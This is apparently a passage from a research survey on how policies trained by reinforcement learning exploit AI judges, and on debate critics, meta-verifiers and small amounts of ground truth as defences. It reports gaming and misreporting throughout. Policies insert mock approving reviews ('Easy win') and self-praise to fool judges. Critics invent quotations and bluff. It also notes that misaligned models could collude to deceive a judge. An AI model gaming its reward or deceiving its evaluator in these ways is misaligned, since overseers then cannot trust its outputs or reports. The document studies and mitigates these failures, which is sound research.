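In this study, fine-tuning one judge made it more accurate on ordinary answers but much easier to exploit in training. The judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is a version of a small DeepSeek model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard questions, however, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

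The two judges graded policies with the same starting weights, so the difference came from what each judge accepted. The next table adds other judges from the study.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on ordinary answers | How often it accepts a lone opening brace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | 0.4% or less |
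| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not measured | 84.7% |

A judge's size and release date did not reliably predict whether it could be exploited. The smallest judge, xVerify, was built only for checking answers, and no policy exploited it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 14 times as large and just as accurate on ordinary answers, yet it accepted the brace on more than two-thirds of the problems. The 35-billion-parameter model, which is newer and larger but uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, did even worse. A related model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8, accepted each fixed test string on at most 1.5% of problems.

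Ordinary accuracy measurements miss these flaws because untrained policies almost never trigger them. Only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 flawed patterns in the study. A judge could accept all 19 with no visible effect on its accuracy, and training could later make one of those patterns the policy's usual answer.

The rarity also limits what the study shows. At their natural rates, none of the patterns would have spread within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the policy beforehand by adding them to its fine-tuning data. The patterns made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 4% in the six later runs. The experiments therefore test which available flaw a policy will exploit, but give little evidence of how often exploitation would arise on its own. They also cover only one small policy and patterns that researchers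 already knew about, whereas nobody would have anticipated the tactic that fooled gpt-oss-120b before training started.

Exposure still applies to essays and advice, but it is harder to measure. A developer could count how often a policy flatters the user and how often the judge prefers the flattering answer, but people would have to decide which of those preferences are mistakes.

### Why hard questions are the dangerous ones

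Developers have most reason to want a strong judge on questions that the policy usually gets wrong, and these were the only questions that led to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs. They compared a hard set of questions with an easy one. The starting policy was right 17% of the time on the hard set and 76% of the time on the easy set. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set. In the other 5 pairs, it didn't exploit the judge on either set.

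Part of the reason is how GRPO scales rewards. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The 7 and 8 appear because this version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard questions, which gives a weight of 1.9, and about 65% of answers to easy questions, which gives 0.7. A flawed answer accepted on a hard question was often the only one in its group to receive any reward, so it moved the policy more than twice as far as one accepted on an easy question, where several correct answers received the same reward. The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

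A capability gap can therefore either reduce exploitation or increase it. A judge far ahead of its policy is more likely to detect the policy's mistakes. But a policy far behind its task writes few correct answers, so any mistake the judge misses earns a large reward. Zhou's bound on the judge–truth gap also suggests this. Giving the policy questions it can sometimes solve may reduce exploitation as much as using a better judge, though no study has compared the two.

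### Capable models with doubtful taste

Much of the work that developers would like AI judges to assess falls outside mathematics and ordinary conversation. In research, for example, someone has to decide which ideas deserve time and money before any results exist. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models do this for AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

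Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models at general tasks, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer models have not clearly done better. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the benchmark cannot rank these models reliably. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a large gain in general capability brought a comparable gain in this kind of judgment.

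The human standard is itself uncertain. Before discussion, and with no filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Most of the rise to 77% came from discussion, which the models did not have, and from keeping the clearest cases. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one addresses it. Used as a training reward, judgments with this bias would favour proposals that restate the question over proposals that would teach someone something.

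Results look quite different when models can test their ideas against real outcomes. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning problems and had them design experiments, see the results and design more. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

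Designing an experiment and judging a proposal differ in more than feedback, and these studies used different models and measures. Still, the pattern matters for choosing a judge, because leaderboards mostly record work that someone could check, and a model's rank may be a poor guide to its verdicts on work that nobody can check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but if it is right, greater capability has improved that model more as a policy than as a judge.

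## Does an opposing critic keep the judge accurate?

A developer training its most capable model has no stronger judge available. Debate gives a weaker judge both the answer and an argument against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each agent is trained to win. The hope is that the judge can check a specific objection more easily than find the flaw unaided.

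*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to find that training models to debate made a judge more accurate. The judge answered reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and the researchers told each debater which one to defend. The study therefore could not show whether debate improves the answers a policy chooses to give.

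### One model in two roles

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether an opposing critic keeps an AI judge accurate. Under one prompt, a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a competition-style mathematics problem. Under another, the same policy read the solution and argued against it. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was correct. The policy could reason privately in both roles, but the judge saw only the finished text.

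The judge voted eight times on each debate. If a share $r$ of the votes accepted the answer, the answering role earned $r$ and the critic earned $1-r$, so six accepting votes gave the answering role 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards add up to one, one role gains only when the other loses. The critic therefore earns more by getting the judge to reject a correct answer than by admitting that it is correct.

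Each role trained on about half of each batch, and both updated the same weights. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only the debate's first answer after training. They accept even a critic that lies, as long as the first answers improve.

The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, apart from one comparison run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

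### With and without the critic

Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while its verdicts became less accurate. The policy's accuracy rose and then fell. The policy had learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one problem, the policy had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters that remained after lunch. It answered 128, added a mock review in which the critic found no flaws, and wrote "Easy win." The judge accepted 128, although the correct answer is 704. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

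With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy reached a higher peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Held steady |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the improvement as 45% of the performance gap recovered. Using the unrounded accuracies, the calculation is

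$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers, but that gap was under five points. The 45% also compares only peak accuracy. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall after the peak, so a developer with no answer key wouldn't have to find it.

The 45% figure is rough because it pools only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the answer-key peak comes from a single run. If that peak had been one point lower or higher, the share recovered would have been 57% or 37%. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the answering role. Slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

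### What the critic has to change

With any judge, the policy's training signal for correctness is the margin between the judge's true-positive rate $t$ and its false-positive rate $f$. A critic raises its reward by lowering either rate, but it helps the policy only if it lowers $f$ more than it lowers $t$.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. They counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy and $p$ is the pass rate, their formula simplifies to

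$$(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

This measure reflects both wrong answers the judge accepts and correct answers it rejects, which matters once a critic is present. If 80% of answers were correct, a judge that accepted 80% at random would have no judge–truth gap, but its coefficient would be zero. The next table gives made-up rates for a policy that is right 80% of the time.

| | Correct answers accepted ($t$) | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | $t-f$ | Verdicts that are right | Coefficient |
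|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% | 0.33 |
| Critic that finds real errors | 88% | 30% | 58 points | 84% | 0.55 |
| Critic that bluffs | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% | 0.25 |

In the last row, the judge rejects most correct answers and half of its verdicts are wrong. But a correct answer still does better than a wrong one by the same margin as before, so the policy can keep improving while the critic exploits the judge.

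### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that ran over a limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. Kenton and colleagues still think exploitation by the critic is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

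A short critique can be enough to expose an error. In one debate under a 100-word limit, the policy based its answer on a minimum value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. Subtler errors can take more explaining, and a limit strict enough to stop the critic from overwhelming the judge with text may also rule out that explanation. The researchers acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how many sound objections the limit suppressed.

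The limit did not make the critic honest either. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to attack in others, but the reward overrode the instruction and training produced the same behaviour in both.

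Wells and colleagues (2026), in a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that the policy improved while exploitation of the judge worsened. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both policy and critic on easier mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The policy's accuracy rose throughout, reaching a level between a run without a critic and a run with an answer key. But when the critic had a second turn, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic had learned to say at first that a solution looked right, then attack it in the final turn, when the policy could no longer reply. This resembles the bluffing critic in the table. The curves come from a single random seed.

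Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the Qwen policy, which had nearly mastered its problems at the start. They think this led Wells and colleagues to hold it back by capping its output at 768 tokens. The length of the critiques may also matter, since that cap still allowed attacks several times as long as 150 words. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in another form of debate, a game between a prover and an estimator. They also report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

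### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Debate is meant for judges that can't solve the problem themselves, so Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, with its reasoning turned off and its visible response limited to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge sooner than it exploited the standard judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the answering role slowed it further. The three setups ranked the same way on the policy's accuracy.

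With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as the standard judge did with a critic. The weakened judge was less accurate from the start, but its accuracy declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that how fast a judge's accuracy declines may matter more than how accurate it is. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal with the standard judge brought no benefit, probably because the critic already kept that judge accurate.

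In debates before the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that it was based on a misreading of the problem. The rebuttals used bold text, capitals and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal than when it heard only the critic, who easily swayed it.

In another test, the researchers told the policy to give a convincing but wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as under the normal prompt. They also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge accepted many of them, but the policy's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. The researchers acknowledge that a prompt instruction is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead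 might not stop so easily.

### Does the critic need training?

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, a developer could avoid teaching a model to attack correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the policy. Selection experiments suggest that this training isn't necessary.

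In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. Let $J(a,c)$ be the judge's score for answer $a$ after it reads critique $c$. A perfect critic would choose the most damaging critique, and a perfect opponent would choose the answer that survives it best:

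$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c).$$

They approximated this by selecting among up to 20 answers and 10 critiques. On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique reversed the drop in accuracy, and replacing it with the most damaging critique made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

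These results cover only 28 questions, and the judge gave its verdict in a single token without reasoning. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that spreads from one question to all the others, as impersonating the judge did. Over a long training run, a policy can learn what a frozen critic tends to miss, which may be why frozen critics were enough here but failed in reinforcement learning.

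Wu et al. (2026) also found in *RLAC* that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones for factual writing and code. Their method verifies the errors the critic points out, so the critic isn't rewarded for making them up. This is an easier setting than a debate in which the judge has only the two sides' arguments.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how well a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers to programming problems and grid puzzles, without any training or selection. A critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the judge's false-positive rate was 7 to 10 points lower than when it saw only the answering model's case, and it rejected correct answers about as often, which matches the pattern of the helpful critic in the table.

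In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when there was a critic. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI judges and calls preventing judge exploitation an open challenge for debate training.

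Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether a critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before using it. These checks take little work, but their critic could agree with the answer and wasn't rewarded for winning. A critic that passes both checks could become much less honest once training rewards it with $1-r$.

Even an honest critic may have trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, in effect a trained verifier, learned to do this reasonably well. A critic rewarded for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could learn to recognize correct solutions, but the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn how to persuade it.

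### Would any fixed judge fail?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimization will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it. In all their experiments with a judge alone, the policy exploited the judge. Exploits also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the policy's ability to persuade the judge generalized better than its mathematical ability, presumably because one trick can work on every question.

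Some judges in other studies resisted exploitation. In most of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy never exploited its judge. When they left out the planted flaws and used a judge known to be vulnerable, only five of the policy's 76,800 answers had the kinds of flaws they tracked, and exploitation never began. But these runs lasted only 300 steps, and the judges could see the correct answer. Zhou's commit-first judge also resisted exploitation, but only in short runs on problems it could usually solve.

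*RLSR* (2025) reports what looks like a stronger counterexample. In its integration run with GPT-4o as judge, the policy was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. But integrals are easy to check, and we don't know what would have happened after another thousand steps.

None of these cases refutes the conjecture, because the conjecture doesn't specify how much optimization counts as strong. If a judge isn't exploited, anyone can say that the run was too short or the policy too weak. To make the conjecture testable, its proponents would have to name a judge, a policy and a number of steps in advance. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that exploitation is common when a capable policy trains for a long time against a judge that has to assess persuasive text without a reference answer.

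Additions other than a critic can also reduce judge exploitation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The policy soon learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty and a penalty on steep gradients each prevented the worst of this, but the gradient penalty gave better final accuracy. It favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. Training with a weaker judge and the gradient penalty worked as well as training with a stronger judge and no gradient penalty.

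Neither penalty is a general solution. A KL penalty did not prevent exploitation in Liu and colleagues' experiments on general instructions. The gradient penalty assumes that exploits lie where the reward is steep, and the paper warns that it could encourage exploitation if a judge gives undeserved high scores across a broad, flat region. Kenton and colleagues tried other additions that made matters worse. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side. When the policy had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

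They expect debate to scale better than such methods because the critic improves with the policy. This argument holds only if the critic uses its added skill to find real errors, but their unrestricted critic used it to persuade the judge.

### What mathematics leaves out

The judge can check a mathematical objection. When the critic said that a variable could not reach a certain value, the judge could do the algebra. But a critic can always find something to object to in an essay or a piece of moral advice, and the judge can't use a calculation to tell a serious fault from a well-phrased quibble. With a reward of $1-r$, the critic would learn to raise whichever objections persuaded the judge, and the policy would learn to write answers that avoid them. If the judge gave too much weight to complaints about tone or certainty, for example, the policy could learn to give bland, overly cautious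 advice.

Mathematics is also harder in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so even after a valid objection the judge might have to solve the problem itself. If the task rewarded sound reasoning, the judge could rule on the objection directly, which is closer to how debate is supposed to help. Debate could therefore work better on other tasks than it did on competition problems.

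The experiments also don't show how training as a critic affects the model's other behavior. The model that produces the final answers spends half of its training learning to win arguments, sometimes with invented quotations. Accuracy on mathematics problems would not show whether this behavior carries over to advice or conversation. The method also relies on the model trying to win in both roles, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

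For tasks without answer keys, they suggest training small models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, held out of training, in place of correct answers. That judge could still share the training judge's faults, as the stronger models in Liu and colleagues' experiments did, so people would need to read some of the debates and decide which objections were sound.

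## How much outside truth does a loop need?

People who decide which objections in a debate are sound supply ground truth from outside the loop. Outside truth can enter a loop without being part of the reward. In their self-judged Countdown runs, Simonds and colleagues used it only to show which judging prompt was safe. Any estimate of how little outside truth a loop needs has to count what enters through the starting data, the choice of questions and the decision to stop, as well as through the rewards.

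### A proof checker built on expert scores

A mathematical proof can't be checked against a final answer, and software such as Lean can check it only if it is written in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, with another model as judge. This is perhaps the clearest case of a judge that stayed useful while the policy improved.

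The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had small errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's faults and predicts its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

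That reward left a loophole, because the verifier could predict the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the faults. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those scores to check whether the reported faults were real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. Those ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so some of the rise could come from the verifier exploiting it.

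The policy earned the verifier's score for each proof it wrote. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call its work correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the policy's own score and $m$ the rating of its self-assessment, a properly formatted response earned

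$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a policy can't fix an error, it maximizes its reward by reporting the error, though a good proof still gets a far higher reward. However, $s$ comes from the verifier, so the policy learns to predict the verifier's judgment. If the verifier misses a fault, the policy gets a higher reward for rating the proof perfect than for reporting the fault.

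### Replacing the experts with computation

In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier first, then started the policy from its weights. The next verifier started from a checkpoint that combined proof-writing and verification skills. As the proofs got better, their errors became harder to find and expert labelling became slower, so the researchers automated the labelling.

For each new proof, the verifier wrote many separate analyses. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the report several times, and most of the checks had to confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed no fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

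Repeated search helps because a verifier that usually misses a fault may still find it occasionally. If one analysis finds the fault with probability $q$, then $n$ analyses all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. At $q = 10\%$, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if $q$ is zero, no number of analyses will find the fault, so the procedure labels the flawed proof as perfect and the next verifier trains on that label.

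The automatic labels therefore depend on the earlier expert scores of proofs and critiques. They can help the verifier reliably detect a fault it already detects sometimes, but they can't reveal one it never detects. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure. They also report no run with fewer expert scores, so the minimum number needed is unknown.

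Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from China's 2024 olympiad, using a search that kept 64 candidate proofs per problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is strong evidence against serious exploitation, because a policy that had mainly learned to fool its verifier would present flawed proofs as finished. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but that is weaker evidence because its own verifier scored the proofs.

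### True answers on 1% of prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much truth a self-judge needs during training. Qwen3-4B-Base attempted GSM8K problems, and the same model, with its current weights, then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". Over six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when the model was trained with an answer key.

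With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. Solutions filled up with empty justifications and repetitions of the final answer. In one problem, a customer had ordered $15 of food and needed to reach $18 for free delivery. The policy gave the answer 12 before any working, then wrote that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Averaging the self-judge's verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

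Rentschler and Roberts then put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for some training questions and left the policy's prompt unchanged. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had correct answers for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly with 1%, which is about one known answer per 96-prompt update. The researchers say only that these runs went far past the point where accuracy levelled off, and they plot the collapse without stating its size or the number of updates. A much longer run might need more than 1%.

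A rough calculation suggests why so few answers can be enough. The policy can't tell which prompts come with a known answer, so a trick has to pay off on average across all of them. Let $g$ be what the trick gains on an ordinary prompt and $l$ what it loses when the judge knows the answer. The trick stops paying once the share of prompts with known answers exceeds

$$\frac{g}{g+l}.$$

Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 90% after a plain, correct solution and 99% after a trick. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the trick gains 0.095. Suppose also that when the judge knows the answer, the probabilities are 99% for the correct solution and 0.01% for the trick, a loss of 9.2. The trick then stops raising the average reward once the judge knows the answer to about 1% of the problems. If the reward were the plain probability, that threshold would be about 8%. These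 figures are invented, but they show that the 1% result may depend on a reward with very large penalties. The researchers' version of GRPO also skipped the usual division by the standard deviation, which would have shrunk those penalties.

The calculation fails if the policy can tell prompts with known answers from those without. For example, if only the mathematics problems had known answers, the policy could still gain reward by using a trick in its essays. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reward hacking occasionally persisted on unlabelled questions even when the labelled ones gave sensible rewards, though it does not establish why.

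It also matters which questions get true answers. Training on a majority-vote reward can collapse into one stock answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that giving true answers to well-chosen questions, from among those the majority got wrong, substantially reduced this collapse. The comparison relied on already knowing which majorities were wrong, so a developer would have to find those questions some other way. Timing may matter as well. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) found, in a loop that trained search agents, that the policy soon exploited a fixed reward model and that training the two together delayed this. The paper suggests saving a small, carefully chosen batch of real data for the reward model until the final rounds.

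Some papers report steady gains without any labels. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) combines the judgments of several different policies and gives less weight to doubtful ones. Its results improved smoothly as the training set grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000 examples, and came close to matching training on true answers. But Rentschler and Roberts's panel of judges collapsed, so using several models can't be the whole explanation.

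### Checking the questions instead of the answers

Outside truth can also enter through the choice of training questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one model write short Python programs and then predict what each would print. Predictions earned reward for matching the real output in some runs, and for matching the model's other predictions in others. They also varied whether a program had to pass a check before entering the training set. The check ran the program twice and accepted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

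They repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has one definite result. The table gives final accuracy.

| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Python (14% before training), rewarded for the real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Python, rewarded for agreement | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Artificial language (53% before training), rewarded for the real output | 61% | 50–58% |
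| Artificial language, rewarded for agreement | 60–63% | 18–38% |

With the check in place, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct predictions, although in one version of these runs the model was never given the correct output. Without the check, the Python training set filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on display details, and the model could not learn to predict those outputs even when it was rewarded for matching the true ones.

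Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict check is enough for stability, but this probably doesn't hold beyond their setting. Self-Rewarded Training collapsed on the DAPO problems even though they all have definite answers. Using outside truth in the wrong place can even do harm. When Pu and colleagues removed the check and used the real outputs only to reward the model for writing difficult programs, the agreement-based loop collapsed faster. They think the programs became cleaner, which made the model's answers more likely to agree with each other.

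### Mixed rewards in large systems

Developers of large models usually combine checkable tasks with judged ones. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with about a trillion parameters that learned from answer keys and software tests, and from its own judgments on tasks such as creative writing. Moonshot first used preference data to train the model to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, the model compared its own answers in pairs against several rubrics, including some that people had written for particular instructions. Moonshot also kept training the model's judgment on its latest answers to checkable tasks, hoping this would also improve its judgment on tasks without an answer key.

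The report doesn't compare this critic with one that never received the updates, so it gives no direct evidence that the transfer happened. Checkable tasks can train a critic to detect wrong results, but they don't show whether it overrates a certain tone. The rubrics forbade two known tricks, opening with compliments and explaining why the answer is good. They also discouraged hedging, and the researchers warn that the model may overstate its certainty as a result.

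The best outside evidence is Kimi K2's ranking on a public site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. It placed fifth overall in July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes. This suggests that the finished model is good, but it doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, and voters, too, may like confident answers. The model's 85% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard is weaker evidence, because a small policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments scored higher there by exploiting its graders.

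*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a model that predicts how a terminal, website or phone would respond to an agent's action. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, for a total score of up to 25. For some tasks, ordinary code also checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25. The researchers combined the judge's scores and the code's scores in a ratio of 9 to 1.

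The policy learned to insert praise for itself, such as a line saying that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Praise neither raises nor lowers the score from an ordinary code check. If the ratio is a weighting of the two scores, failing a check loses 2.5 points, so a wrong prediction still scores higher overall if its wording adds more than 2.8 points to the judge's score. The researchers' other two countermeasures address these tactics more directly. The judge had to grade predictable content, such as a file's text, by exact match, so praise there earned nothing. It also saw only the text marked as the prediction, not the policy's reasoning.

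The smaller version of the model improved on all five criteria over 440 steps. Its factual accuracy had the largest relative gain, rising from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, which is some evidence that training improved more than wording. The researchers give no separate figures for the three countermeasures, so it is unclear how much the 10% share helped.

Code can also catch faults that a critic misses. Li and Shi found that self-critics detected violations that were obvious in the text but almost never detected bookkeeping failures, such as overwriting a file without reading it first. Giving the critic the rules didn't help, and neither did making it larger.

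Rentschler and Roberts ran a rare direct test of what a judge adds to an answer key. They trained a model on questions about short texts, using either the key alone or the key plus an equally weighted reward from a self-judge that checked whether the text supported the answer. Adding the judge raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test where the text contradicts common knowledge, but lowered it from 62.1% to 57.0% on held-out questions of the kinds used in training.

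### Stopping in time

The least demanding use of outside truth is to choose a checkpoint by testing each one on validation questions with trusted answers, while keeping those answers out of the reward. Choosing one of 50 checkpoints conveys less than six bits of information ($\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$). Choosing a checkpoint this way can preserve the best policy that training has produced, but it can't repair the judge or improve the policy beyond that point. Rentschler and Roberts likewise found that early stopping avoids the collapse but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

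A small validation set is enough to detect a large collapse. With 100 questions and accuracy near 90%, the standard error is three points, so a 15-point fall would be detectable but a slow two-point loss would not. Zhu and colleagues checked the judge's fidelity instead, using only 32 labels.

The validation questions must also test what the loop is changing. Pu and colleagues let a controlled share of bad programs through their check and trained on agreement. When 40% got through, accuracy at predicting outputs had already collapsed, but the average over a broader set of tests was still close to its starting level. The gap between the reward and the truth on training questions gave a much earlier warning, growing from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5% of bad programs got through.

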